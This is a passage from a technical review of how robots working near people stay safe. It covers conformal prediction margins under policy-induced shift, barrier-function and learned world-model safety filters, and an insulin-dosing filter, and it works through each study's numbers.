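where p is the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and q is the cost of asking. If fetching the wrong mug costs 2 points, a question costs 1, and the guess is wrong 40 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 and the robot should just bring a mug. If the choice is between two ways of carrying a knife past a child and a mistake costs 1,000, it should ask even if p is only 0.2 percent. KnowNo would treat the two cases alike if the model's confidence were the same, because its threshold doesn't depend on what is at stake. Pourasghari and colleagues point to newer methods that do take this into account, including one that chooses questions by the expected value of the information they would bring.

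A cautious default works only if the robot knows which reading is cautious. For example, a plastic tray is the safer choice in a microwave but melts in an oven. The checking model in HazardArena recognised no threats to property, so a default based on its judgement would let the robot put a wedding ring in the bin. The robot's estimate of p is also least reliable when a mistake would do the most harm. With L at 1,000 and q at 1, the robot needs to be 99.9 percent sure before it acts alone, and calibrating to that level takes at least 999 examples of the same kind of danger.

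Acting on a default interpretation of an unclear instruction is much easier to justify when the robot is fetching a mug than when it is fetching a knife. If a wrong guess would do little harm and is easy to undo, the robot should act and let the person correct it. If some interpretations are more dangerous than others, asking is usually worth the annoyance, provided that the robot doesn't offer the dangerous ones as options. Holding still while waiting for the answer can also be unsafe, so a robot that becomes unsure while carrying a pan of hot oil should put the pan down before it asks.

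## Does a guarantee survive when people react to the robot?

When a robot carries a pan of hot oil past the cook, the cook may step back, wait, or hurry through first. If engineers change the robot's policy, these reactions change too, so recordings of how people reacted to the old policy may no longer describe how they react to the new one. This is called policy-induced shift, a distribution shift that the robot itself causes.

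Pedestrians' reactions to a self-driving car can undo its safety margin. Suppose engineers record pedestrians crossing in front of a car that always keeps a wide distance. Hardly anybody changes course because of the car, so a program that expects everyone to walk straight on makes only small errors, and conformal prediction turns these into a margin of half a metre. The car can now pass much closer, but this makes pedestrians stop or jump aside, which takes them well over half a metre from their predicted paths. The margin no longer holds because it was based on how people behaved when the car kept its distance.

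Recording the data again doesn't solve the problem. The new data contain larger errors, so the margin grows, the car keeps further away, and pedestrians go back to walking straight on, which leaves the margin too cautious. Bounds for a known amount of shift don't help much either, because the amount depends on the policy the engineers are about to choose.

### Correcting the margin in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by calculating how strongly people could react to the next policy before the robot uses it. They start with a radius large enough to be safe whatever the robot does. The robot plans a path that stays outside a circle of this radius around each predicted position of the person. The procedure then repeats four steps:

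1. Run the current plan many times. For each run, record the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions.
2. Use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a radius, q, that is large enough for the current policy.
3. Calculate how much further people could stray under the next policy, and add that distance to q to get the new radius.
4. Plan again with the new radius.

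The difficulty is in step 3, because the next policy depends on the new radius. Let r be the current radius, and let κ be the largest distance by which people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. It is the product of two sensitivities: how much the robot's commands change when the radius changes, and how far people's paths move when the commands change. The new radius is large enough if

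new radius ≥ q + κ × |new radius − r|

When q is smaller than r, the smallest radius that satisfies this condition is

new radius = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, the errors give q = 0.5 metres, and κ is 0.25. The new radius is then (0.5 + 0.5)/1.25 = 0.8 metres. This is 1.2 metres smaller than the current radius, and the change can move people's paths by at most 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 metres. The new radius covers both q and this shift, since 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Ordinary recalibration would have set the radius to 0.5 metres, with no allowance for people's reaction to the change.

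The rule moves the radius 1/(1 + κ) of the way from r to q, which is 80 percent here. If people are more sensitive to the robot, the radius shrinks more slowly. If q turns out larger than r, the radius has to grow, and the rule becomes (q − κr)/(1 − κ). With r = 0.8 and q = 0.9, this gives 0.93 metres, slightly more than q, because a larger circle also changes the robot's behaviour. This works only if κ is below 1, because at 1 or above, each metre added to the radius could add a metre or more to the errors, and the circle might never be large enough to cover them.

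In their car study, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for at least 90 percent of runs under the new policy to be safe. The theorem guarantees this with 95 percent confidence over the random draw of recorded runs. To get that confidence from 1,000 runs, they set q to the 939th smallest error, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st. The guarantee applies before anyone has interacted with the new policy, provided the robot can find a plan that respects the new radius.

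### Pedestrians and drones

In the car study, a simulated pedestrian walks at half a metre per second, and a nearby car repels the pedestrian at up to 1 metre per second. The car must stay at least 80 centimetres away. The prediction ignores the car, so every reaction to it counts as a prediction error.

Two methods calibrated once and kept a radius of about 54 centimetres. Their coverage over a whole run fell to near zero, against a target of 90 percent. A method that recalibrated in every round but left out the correction also fell to near zero in the early rounds, then recovered once its radius stabilised. With the correction, the radius settled near 78 centimetres and coverage stayed on target. The car reached its goal more efficiently with the smaller circles, so comparing performance alone would have favoured the methods that failed to maintain coverage.

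These pedestrians move directly away from the car, so many of those who left the circle were probably safer than predicted, and coverage near zero doesn't mean that the car hit nearly everyone. A cook who reaches across the robot's arm for the salt, however, leaves the circle in the dangerous direction. The drop was so steep because all the pedestrians reacted by the same formula, with random variation of only about 11 centimetres in each direction over the 5 seconds of a run. A circle that is slightly too small for one of them is therefore too small for nearly all of them. Real people vary more, so coverage would probably fall less abruptly.

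In the other study, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6 and started with a radius of 8 metres. After 200 runs, q was about 1.31 metres, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius was close to 1 metre, and the quadcopter made much better progress towards its goal.

No method had a collision in this study, even without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the five other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in a group where every quadcopter did so. Their behaviour was based on having careful neighbours, so it hardly changed with the margin. The study therefore shows that the method can shrink an overcautious margin, but not that the correction prevents collisions.

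The value of κ, 0.6, is also outside the range for which the paper proves that the radius settles. In the proof, each round multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.6 this factor is 3, the worst case for rounds in which the radius has to grow. In rounds where it shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, which probably explains why the radius settled anyway. The safety guarantee for each round doesn't require the radius to settle, only that 0.6 is a true upper limit on the reaction.

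Better evidence for the correction comes from robots that work as a team. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated teams of three ground robots and three drones moving in formation around obstacles. The correction kept coverage above its 90 percent target. Without it, coverage fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. When each robot corrected only for changes in its own margin, coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth update, because each robot also reacts to changes in the others. A household with two robots would have the same problem if engineers updated both but calibrated each one separately.

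### How predictable people would have to be

The correction assumes that a small change in the robot's behaviour causes only a small change in a person's path. This is plausible when someone leans back a little as the arm comes closer. But when a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor, the person has to pass on one side or the other. Moving the robot's path by 5 centimetres could change which side they choose and put them a metre from where they would have been. Allowing for this would require a κ far above 1.

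The robot's own plan also has to change smoothly as the radius changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that it does for planning problems with a single best solution and no competing routes, but avoiding people often involves a choice of routes. If the gap between the cook and the counter is just too narrow at a radius of 61 centimetres but wide enough at 60, shrinking the radius by 1 centimetre sends the robot through the gap instead of round the table. A slower version of the method avoids this assumption by planning for several radii and comparing the plans, but it still requires knowing how strongly people react to a change of plan.

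That sensitivity is hard to obtain. The paper gives a formula for it, but the value can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a difference in somebody's position could grow by 10 percent at each step, it could become 117 times as large over the 50 steps of the car study. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change in people's paths. But to try the small radii, the robot would have to work close to people with margins that nobody has shown to be safe. A simulator avoids that danger, but the estimate then depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

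For machines, engineers can derive the sensitivity from the control programs. Cherenson and Panagou did this for six drones that carry a load together, and every change they measured stayed below the calculated limit. This method won't work for the cook, who has no control program. Engineers could instead run two cautious policies in random order with volunteers and compare the prediction errors. This would show how much people react to that change in policy, but it would not rule out a stronger reaction to the next one.

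At the paper's settings, each update also requires at least 150 runs, and the car study used 1,000. A household robot that unloads the dishwasher once a day would need five months for 150 runs and almost three years for 1,000. Robots in many homes could pool their data, but the guarantee would then be an average over those homes, and a family that reacts unusually might get much less protection. The 5 percent chance of an unlucky set of recordings also adds up with each update, which leaves no guarantee for a series of 20 updates.

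People may change over those months even if the robot doesn't. The theory assumes that people's reactions depend on the robot's current policy, not on what they have learned from earlier encounters. But the cook who has learned that the arm always gives way reaches across it sooner, even though the policy is the same. The correction is still zero, because it grows only with changes to the policy.

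The remaining assumptions are that a safe starting radius can be found for the first round and that the policy is a sequence of commands fixed before the run starts. A safe radius is easy to find for a car in an empty car park. In a narrow kitchen, a 2-metre circle around the cook may leave the robot no path to the cupboard, so it could never collect the data needed to shrink the circle. A robot that followed a fixed sequence of commands exactly could not stop for a child who came through the door during the run.

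### Repeating the calibration until it settles

If people's reaction is hard to bound, engineers can recalibrate until the margin stops changing. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a condition under which this works. For example, if two margins 10 centimetres apart always lead to new margins at most 5 centimetres apart, each round at least halves the distance to a single final margin. If the new margins could be 12 centimetres apart, the margin might never settle. The ordinary guarantee applies again only at the final margin, because the robot then uses the same margin under which engineers collected the data.

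Binny and Dixit tested this with simulated vehicles that had to cross an area without colliding. Success means that the vehicle reached its goal in time and nobody collided. A miss is a prediction error larger than the margin, and the targets were at most 15 percent misses with two vehicles and 10 percent with three:

| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Misses | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
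| Two | One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three | One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, with a retrained predictor | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was much too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and much too optimistic with three. Policy-induced shift can therefore make a margin too large or too small, and engineers can't assume that a fixed safety factor will cover it. Retraining the predictor in each round helped most with three vehicles, because it reduced the prediction errors instead of only measuring them.

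With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining met its stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins started to change again. A margin that has stopped changing may therefore have settled only temporarily, and running a few extra rounds is an easy way to check. The procedure also begins with no margin, which caused a collision in 43 percent of the two-vehicle runs. That is harmless in a simulator, but the first round of data collection around people should start with a large margin, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

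Repetition doesn't have to take months if the reactions are simulated. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, run the loop while the robot moves through a crowd. The robot makes a plan, a simulator generates people's reactions to it, and conformal prediction turns the resulting errors into new margins. The robot then replans with these margins, up to ten times before its next move. The simulated people choose their velocities with ORCA, a standard algorithm for avoiding collisions in a group. The loop runs in real time on an ordinary graphics card.

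In 100 simulated runs among ten people, the main version of the method covered people's positions over the next 1.25 seconds 93 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a margin calibrated beforehand on people without a robot. But the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 runs with the method and 99 with the precalibrated margin, so the better coverage didn't make a measurable difference to safety.

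If the loop converges, Huang and colleagues guarantee that the robot avoids everyone over the next few steps with a probability of at least

1 − α × number of people × number of steps

where α is the error rate allowed for each prediction. With their settings of 5 percent and five steps, this is 75 percent for one person and 0 for four. For the ten people in the main test it is below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing. A much smaller α would fix this at the price of larger circles, and Huang and colleagues already found that large circles can leave the robot without any permitted plan. It then falls back on an earlier plan, and the guarantee lapses if it follows that plan for too long.

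The simulated crowd used ORCA in both calibration and testing. This probably explains why one round of the loop worked about as well as ten, and Huang and colleagues expect that real people would require more. But more rounds can't correct a simulator that models people inaccurately. If simulated cooks always step back from the arm and the real cook reaches across it, the loop will settle on a margin suited to the simulated cooks.

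### Widening the margin while the robot works

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts to errors as they happen, so it doesn't need a model of how the person reacts. After each prediction, the program checks whether the person stayed inside the circle. A miss makes the next circle larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller. For example, with a target error rate of 5 percent and a learning rate of 0.01, a miss lowers the tolerated error rate by 0.95 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so it takes 19 hits to offset one miss.

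This keeps the average miss rate close to the target in the long run, even if people's behaviour keeps changing. But a robot would still meet a 5 percent target if it missed every prediction for one minute, while a child ran around it, and none for the next 19 minutes. Huang and colleagues object that the average is meaningful only after a long period of interaction. In their tests with only five people, coverage under the adaptive method fell below the intended 75 percent in a notable number of runs, because the previous 7.5 seconds supplied too little data.

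A robot can react sooner if it detects that a person's movements no longer fit its model. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this in 2018, applying the Boltzmann model's β to how people walk. A high β concentrates the prediction on the model's most likely route, and a low β spreads it over many routes. The robot updates its estimate of β after each observed step and widens its prediction when the person does something unlikely under the model.

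Suppose the robot predicts that the cook will walk straight to the sink and assigns a 90 percent probability to a high β. The cook instead steps sideways to avoid a puddle that the robot hasn't detected. If the probability of such a step is 5 percent under the high β and 25 percent under the low one, the probability of the high β falls to 64 percent after one step, 26 percent after two and 7 percent after three. The robot can therefore give the cook more room without detecting the puddle. Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small drone flying near a walking person.

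This suits policy-induced shift well, because the robot doesn't need to know why its predictions have become worse. However, the prediction widens only after the person has done something unexpected. Waiting for three observations may be fine when somebody walks round a puddle but too slow when the cook grabs for a falling knife. The wider prediction also makes the robot stay farther away, and the cook may react to that.

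*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) sets the margin before a surprise occurs, based on how uncertain the situation looks. Conformal risk control limits the expected size of a loss, whereas ordinary conformal prediction limits how often an error exceeds the margin. Suppose the margin is 10 centimetres and the errors are 4, 8, 12 and 30 centimetres. Two errors exceed the margin, by 2 and 20 centimetres, so the average excess across all four is 5.5 centimetres. If the largest error were 13 centimetres, two errors would still exceed the margin, but the average excess would be only 1.25 centimetres. Conformal risk control uses the smallest margin that keeps this average below a limit, with an allowance for limited data.

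Gonzales and colleagues apply this to errors in a safety value, which is calculated from the distance and movement of the robot and the person. A small neural network then chooses a margin for each moment, and a safety filter adjusts the robot's commands accordingly. They compared it with the same kind of filter without a margin for uncertainty and with one fixed margin. The crowd tests used a model of pedestrians learned from real recordings, and in the head-on tests, a simulated person passed at random on the left or right:

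| Margin | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd | Collisions, head-on | Goal reached, head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

With the fixed margin, the robot was so cautious that it rarely reached its goal, and in the crowd it still had more than three times as many collisions as with the adjusted margin. This may be partly because its caution kept it among people for longer.

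The method aims for 99 percent safety, but Gonzales and colleagues report that it falls short because the network's margins are imperfect. The theorem also covers only a single time step. If the steps were independent, a robot that met the target could still violate its minimum distance in 55 percent of the 80-step head-on runs. The measured rate was 15 percent. These violations did not always lead to collisions, because the robot often recovered its distance in time.

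Policy-induced shift is still a problem for this approach. The pedestrian recordings contain no robots, so the model can't have learned how people react to one. Engineers also calibrate the margins with a baseline policy, which the filter then changes. The theorem does include a term s for data that aren't exchangeable, but Gonzales and colleagues note that s is hard to compute and expect it to be small. To turn the limit on the average into a 99 percent probability, the theorem adds an extra margin of

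(α + s) / 0.01

where α is the limit on the average excess, 0.01 in the experiments. With no shift, the extra margin is 1, which raises the minimum distance between a robot and a person who are both standing still from 1 metre to 1.4. With s = 0.05 it is 6, and the minimum distance becomes 2.6 metres, more than many kitchens have room for.

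## Can a safety filter make up for a policy's errors?

A safety filter sits outside the policy and enforces a margin around a person by changing unsafe actions before they reach the motors. The filter needs no information about the task, so the same one can guard a policy that learned from clumsy human takeovers and one that starts moving after an empty instruction.

Filters change actions by masking, replacement or projection. Masking removes unsafe actions from a list of options, so the policy chooses among the rest. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a backup, such as braking. Projection makes the smallest change that turns the proposed action into a safe one. If the policy steers the arm diagonally towards the cook, projection can remove the part of the movement that closes the distance and keep the sideways part, whereas replacement might stop the arm.

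### The barrier rule

Projection needs a measure of how safe each state is. A control barrier function h is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. At each step, the filter solves

minimise over a: ‖a − a_policy‖²

subject to: h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state)

Here γ is the share of the remaining safety margin that the robot may use up in one step (elsewhere it stands for the discount factor). If the policy's action meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

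Suppose the kitchen robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from a person who is standing still, so h is the distance in centimetres minus 50. The robot makes ten decisions a second, γ is 0.2, and the policy's commands would drive it straight at the person at 1 metre per second, or 10 centimetres per step. At a distance of 150 centimetres, h is 100 and may fall to 80 in one step. This would allow an advance of 20 centimetres, so the filter leaves the policy's 10-centimetre step unchanged. At 80 centimetres, h is 30 and may fall only to 24, so the filter shortens the step to 6 centimetres. The robot slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the boundary.

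Now suppose the camera places the person 10 centimetres too far away:

| True distance | Step allowed with the correct distance | Step allowed with the camera's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 150 cm | 20 cm forward | 22 cm forward |
| 80 cm | 6 cm forward | 8 cm forward |
| 60 cm | 2 cm forward | 4 cm forward |
| 50 cm | none | 2 cm forward |
| 40 cm | at least 2 cm back | none |

The robot now creeps forward to 40 centimetres away, so the error removes a fifth of the protected distance. A smaller γ would only make the robot take longer to get there. Adding the largest plausible error to the minimum distance fixes this, but keeps the robot further away even when the camera is right.

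A wrong prediction about the person reduces the margin faster. If the person is 80 centimetres away and moves 10 centimetres towards the robot when the filter predicts they will stand still, h falls from 30 to 14 in a single time step instead of to 24. Gonzales and colleagues set their margins from such prediction errors and add another margin for the time between decisions, when nothing checks the robot's movement. This additional margin is proportional to the length of the time step, so it doubles if the filter decides half as often.

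### Enough room to brake

The example also assumed that the robot can change its speed instantly. At 1 metre from the person, the rule still allows 1 metre per second. A heavily loaded base that can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop from that speed, so it would reach the person. One step later, the rule would allow it to move only 8 centimetres, but it can't slow down enough to comply.

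*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) therefore checks whether the robot could still recover. Its filter simulates stopping as a backup manoeuvre and tests 20 moments over the next four seconds against 120 laser-scanner distance readings. It combines these 2,400 conditions, and several others, into one smooth function, h. With a single condition, a short formula gives the closest allowed command, which is much faster than solving for thousands of conditions separately.

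They trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross a field of obstacles with the filter already in place, then tested it on three unfamiliar layouts. The mildest had more obstacles than in training, the next had narrower passages, and the last had new obstacle shapes and even tighter gaps. These are the success rates:

| Training and filter | Mild shift | Medium shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
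| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter that checks only the current state | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SAFTER's filter, simplified training | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |

Checking for recovery helps, but under the strongest shift, SAFTER still failed in 38.6 percent of runs. Every failure was a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall, so none came from a cautious robot running out of time. Cinun and Hu prove that their filter keeps a simplified robot safe if the robot updates continuously and always has an allowed action. The proof does not cover sensor noise, hidden obstacles, moving obstacles missing from the model, or errors in following commands.

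The most direct evidence is in the last row of the table. Both SAFTER policies ran behind the same filter. In full training, each policy update accounts for how the filter will alter the policy's actions, while the simplified version omits this. This difference alone lowered success under the strongest shift from 61.4 to 6.2 percent. The filter could not compensate for a policy that kept steering into places where the filter's assumptions failed.

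On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 runs on one layout and 23 of 30 on another, more than any other method Cinun and Hu tried there. The obstacles did not move, so the results are only weak evidence of how SAFTER would perform in a kitchen with people in it.

### A correct filter with the wrong constraint

A filter can correct a bad action only if its constraint describes the real danger. If the robot misunderstands a person, the filter will enforce the misunderstood instruction as reliably as it would have enforced the intended one. Suppose a parent says "stay away from the pram" and the speech recognition returns "pan". The filter will keep the arm away from the pan but let it swing over the pram, and the log will record no violations.

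*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that turns spoken limits into constraints. A person tells a mobile robot to avoid an area, such as a workout corner or an expensive rug. A vision-language model draws a box around the object in the camera image, and depth readings turn the box into a forbidden zone on the floor. The filter then uses reachability analysis to calculate every state from which the robot could no longer avoid the zone, even with the best possible actions, and takes over before the robot enters one.

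In two simulated homes, the robot both avoided the walls and followed the person's wishes only when the filter was combined with language input. Without the spoken limit, the filter did not treat a mat on the floor as an obstacle, so in the home with the workout corner, the robot drove through the forbidden area and the filter never intervened.

The size of the zone depended on the wording. "Floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times as large as the real area, while the vaguer "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times as large, which covered most of the room. A zone that is too large makes the robot take detours and may block its way, but one that is too small is more dangerous because the robot can enter the omitted area without breaking any rule. Santos and colleagues propose calibrating the vision-language model's output so that the inferred zone comes with a statistical assurance.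 The robot could also show people the zone on a screen before relying on it, although the study didn't test this.

Late instructions were also a problem. The filter took 3 seconds to recalculate after a new command, and when the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot could no longer avoid the zone completely. The filter then steered the robot out as quickly as possible. This is a good response if the zone covers a rug, but it may be too late if a toddler has just sat down there.

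### Evidence from diabetes treatment

A filter can do better than the policy if it has better information. The clearest evidence comes from outside robotics. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, all built on the CMDP, to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Each policy learned on one patient and then treated nine others, who absorb and respond to insulin differently.

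On the training patient, seven of the eight algorithms kept blood glucose in the healthy range, 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, 83 to 89 percent of the time. On the unseen patients, this fell to between 74 and 78 percent, and none of the algorithms still met the team's safety targets. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed on the training patient, where it kept glucose in range 37 percent of the time.

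The team then added a filter that takes the policy's most likely doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each combination. If a forecast falls below 80 or rises too high, the filter lowers the probability of that choice. The forecasting network adjusts to each patient using recent readings, while the policy does not change after training.

These are the changes in time spent in the healthy range, in percentage points, for five of the algorithms:

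| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The paper highlights gains of 13 to 14 points for strong algorithms, but these occur only in patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. In that group, CPO with the filter reached 95 percent. PCPO stayed below 46 percent in every group because the filter can only choose among doses that the policy already considers likely, so it can't find a good dose if all of those are bad.

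The filter's guarantee works like the extra distance in the kitchen example. The danger limit is 70 and the filter's threshold is 80, which leaves room for a forecast that is 10 too high. If the forecast error exceeds 10 with probability at most α, any dose the filter permits keeps the patient above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. An unannounced meal or sudden stress can make the forecast much worse. Also, the filter only discourages risky doses, so the policy may still select one.

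Kwon and colleagues switch off the filter's forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80, leaving the policy to act alone, because small errors in that range made the filter overreact and recommend sugar repeatedly. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates. The danger limit is 70, so a patient can cross it without any response from the filter. A kitchen robot with the same design would check its movements while a hand was far away and brake when the hand was almost touching, but let the policy act unchecked in between.

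### Safe actions that lead to a dead end

An action can be safe in itself and still leave the robot stuck. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in VLA policies. Suppose the arm can reach for a plate through a gap between the cook and the wall. A filter that checks only the next movement would allow the reach because it touches nobody, but once the gripper holds the plate, the arm no longer fits back through the gap.

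In the ideal version of the method, the robot scores each action by how likely the policy was to choose it, by its immediate reward and cost, and by how likely the policy is to finish the task safely afterwards. When only safe completion matters, the last factor is the probability of safe completion. A reach that gives the policy a 60 percent chance of finishing safely then scores six times as high as an otherwise equal reach that gives it a 10 percent chance. The robot can't calculate this probability while it works, so the practical version, VICS-G, estimates it roughly from recent events, such as failed attempts to move forward. When VICS-G detects a warning sign, for example that the policy is about to repeat an action that has just failed, it compares about a dozen of the policy's own options. Without a warning sign, it doesn't step in, even if the action leads to a dead end.

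The team tested VICS-G on three kinds of simulated household task, each with an ordinary policy and one trained for safety with SafeVLA. It reduced the safety cost in all six settings, by 1.9 to 57.5 percent, and success stayed within 2.5 points of the unfiltered policy. A stricter method based only on immediate safety reduced the safety cost by 36 to 88 percent, but success was 3.5 to 20.3 points lower.

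Part of the stricter method's advantage comes from shorter runs, since a robot that stops early has less time to do harm. On the hardest task with the ordinary policy, the stricter method's runs were 28 percent shorter. But its safety cost per step was 73 percent lower, so most of the improvement did not come from stopping early. Where an accident could injure someone, a household might well accept more unfinished tasks in return for the added safety.

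Nguyen and colleagues also gave VICS-G feedback on whether the last movement had gone as commanded. When random errors were added to the robot's movements, this feedback lowered the safety cost by a further 9.7 percent, but the confidence interval included zero, so the added benefit is uncertain. Without those errors, the estimated results were better when the feedback was left out. Simulating a few possible futures before one early decision raised the share of tasks completed without any safety cost from 27.9 to 30.2 percent, only four more runs out of 172. In all these tests, VICS-G received safety costs and distances directly from a simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them, with errors like the camera's.

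### Filters that learn from images

Nobody can easily write down h for a leaning stack of plates. A filter can learn it from images instead, with the help of a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers z and predicts how z changes after each action. A second network learns from labelled failures to compute a margin g(z), which is negative if something has already gone wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe how the filter uses these to look ahead. Leaving out discounting, it learns a value

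V(z) = min{ g(z), max over a of V(next z) }

V is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margins along the best available future are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, V is −0.2, so the plates haven't fallen yet but the robot can no longer save them. The filter allows an action if V would stay above a small threshold afterwards, and otherwise switches to a backup policy that maximises V.

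The filter can fail because V is computed from futures predicted by the world model. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that never appeared in the training data. The world model wrongly predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter approves the move.

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next z, and if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter counts the step as unsafe, so the backup policy learns to avoid both known dangers and unfamiliar situations. In 1,000 simulated runs, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, in 30 percent with an ordinary learned filter and in 20 percent with UNISafe. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1 to 8 percent. A version that also reacted to ordinary randomness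 failed slightly less often, in 18 percent of runs, but left 28 percent unfinished.

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, using only recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, which is the more dangerous error. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar situation and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. If the robot starts in a kitchen unlike any in its data, the backup policy relies on the same unreliable predictions as the filter.

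Networks trained on the same data can also agree and all be wrong, as SPiDR's simulators can. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low throughout the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. When the errors grow, it allows for a wider range of possible states and bases its safety estimate on the worst of them. In the slippery zone, it intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

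The guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds this range, and it holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The filter needs that condition because it caps the range at a size based on those runs. Without a cap, it might allow for physically impossible states. A new kind of floor can break the condition and push the errors beyond the cap. Like other adaptive margins, the range widens only after an error has occurred.

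*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) avoids that delay by training the filter against the worst plausible outcome of each action. For a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate, the worst case might involve an unusually oily spatula. On a real arm, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 percent. Deciding what counts as plausible is the difficult part. If the filter also guards against outcomes that can't happen, every movement looks dangerous and the robot stops being useful.

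None of these remedies can restore information that the compression discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what z contains. If a full glass and an empty one produce the same z, the filter must treat them alike, so it either blocks harmless movements of the empty glass or allows the full one to spill.

### When stopping is unsafe

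Many filters stop the robot as a last resort, which is usually right for a wheeled robot among furniture. SAFTER checks that the stopping manoeuvre ends in a state that remains safe for as long as the robot stays there. A stopped robot meets that requirement only if its surroundings also stay still, which SAFTER assumes during each four-second check. A cook walking backwards with a hot pan at 1 metre per second covers 4 metres in that time and can collide with a robot that has stopped correctly.

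Stopping can also prolong harm that has already begun. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against the counter keeps pressing, and a robot that freezes in a doorway may block the way out during a fire. In Santos and colleagues' late-command test, leaving the forbidden zone was better than halting inside it.

In diabetes treatment, withholding insulin can be as harmful as giving too much. Kwon and colleagues compared their filter with simple emergency rules modelled on the automatic cut-off in insulin pumps. These rules often led to worse results than using no filter. A large insulin dose for high glucose pushed it too low, the rules then recommended food, and glucose rose again. An override can therefore cause the next emergency, even if it looks reasonable at the time.

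The right backup manoeuvre depends on what the robot is doing. If its gripper is empty, it can stop, but if its arm has trapped a person's hand, it has to release the pressure and lift. If it is carrying a pan of hot oil, it has to put the pan down before stopping, so the filter must intervene while a clear surface is still within reach. Engineers would need to test each of these manoeuvres as carefully as the policy, because the robot uses them only when something has gone wrong.

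## How can robustness be tested before a robot works near people?

Most robot tests measure how often the robot completes its task. A kitchen robot that puts every plate in the cupboard scores 100 percent even if its arm hits the cook. A safety test also has to record harm, and it needs enough runs with realistic enough people for rare accidents to show up.

### Successful but unsafe

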